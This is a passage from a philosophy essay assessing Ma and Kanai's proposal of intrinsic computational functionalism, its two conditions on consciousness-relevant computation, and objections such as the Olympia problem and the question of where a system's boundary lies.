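Kanai and Ma's requirement that a computation's states be real divisions in a machine comes from a broader proposal. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, June 2026) argues that Putnam, Searle and others confuse interpreting a system as computing something with the system actually computing it. The paper also discusses a recent argument by Lerchner, who points out that the same changing voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth or stock prices. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes a conscious observer and so can't produce consciousness.

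Ma and Kanai agree that such labels depend on an observer. They propose two conditions that any computation must meet if experience is to depend on it:

- It must not depend on labels. Renaming a system's states must not change whether the system carries it out, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we rename the axes of a graph.
- It must consist of variables that constrain one another, and interfering with those variables must have characteristic effects.

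The rock's match with the wheel fails both conditions. It exists only because we called r1 and r4 by the same name, and nothing we could do to the rock would have the effect of a brake. A thermostat's metal strip, described simply, meets the first condition but has only one variable, so there is no other variable for it to constrain. A small network that settles into stored patterns meets both conditions, but Ma and Kanai do not think this makes it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

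A critic could say that choosing which variables to study is also a kind of labelling. Ma and Kanai reply by separating three choices:

| Choice | Example | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Calling a high voltage "1" | No, because another name would lead to the same predictions. |
| Boundary, variables and possible interventions | Describing neurons by their firing rates or by their membrane potentials | Yes, if interfering with the system does not have the predicted effects. |
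| Level of detail | Treating single neurons or whole groups as the units | Yes, because once the other choices are made, the system's own responses determine the answer. |

This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle. An engineer can repair a circuit whose wires are mislabelled, though less conveniently, but the repair will fail if she is wrong about what a wire does. The proposal adds little to Chalmers's reply about the rock itself, but it explains more clearly how someone could discover that a proposed computation isn't there.

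It also faces the Olympia problem. The second condition concerns what would happen under interference, so jamming the idle copies could change whether Olympia meets it. Ma and Kanai would presumably accept this, as defenders of IIT do, but that means accepting that an untouched piece of metal could end an experience such as a toothache.

Their account of the middle row in the table also leaves a gap. They admit that a system does not set its own boundary, so researchers have to draw one, guided by evidence. This is harmless for a heart, because biologists can draw its boundary in different places for different purposes. But if you are in pain, where your experience ends should not depend on what a researcher wants to explain. One researcher could study the whole water computer and another could study half of it, and both could correctly predict the effects of interference without knowing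 how many experiences there were.

Ma and Kanai do not claim to identify which computations matter for consciousness. They mention self-modelling and making information widely available within a system as possible further conditions, each of which needs its own defence. Their theory also requires a rule for choosing the level of detail, and the available rules, including IIT's, may select different levels in the same system. They also set aside the hard problem. A desktop computer can run WordStar and Searle's wall can't, but this difference gives us no reason to think that the computer feels anything.
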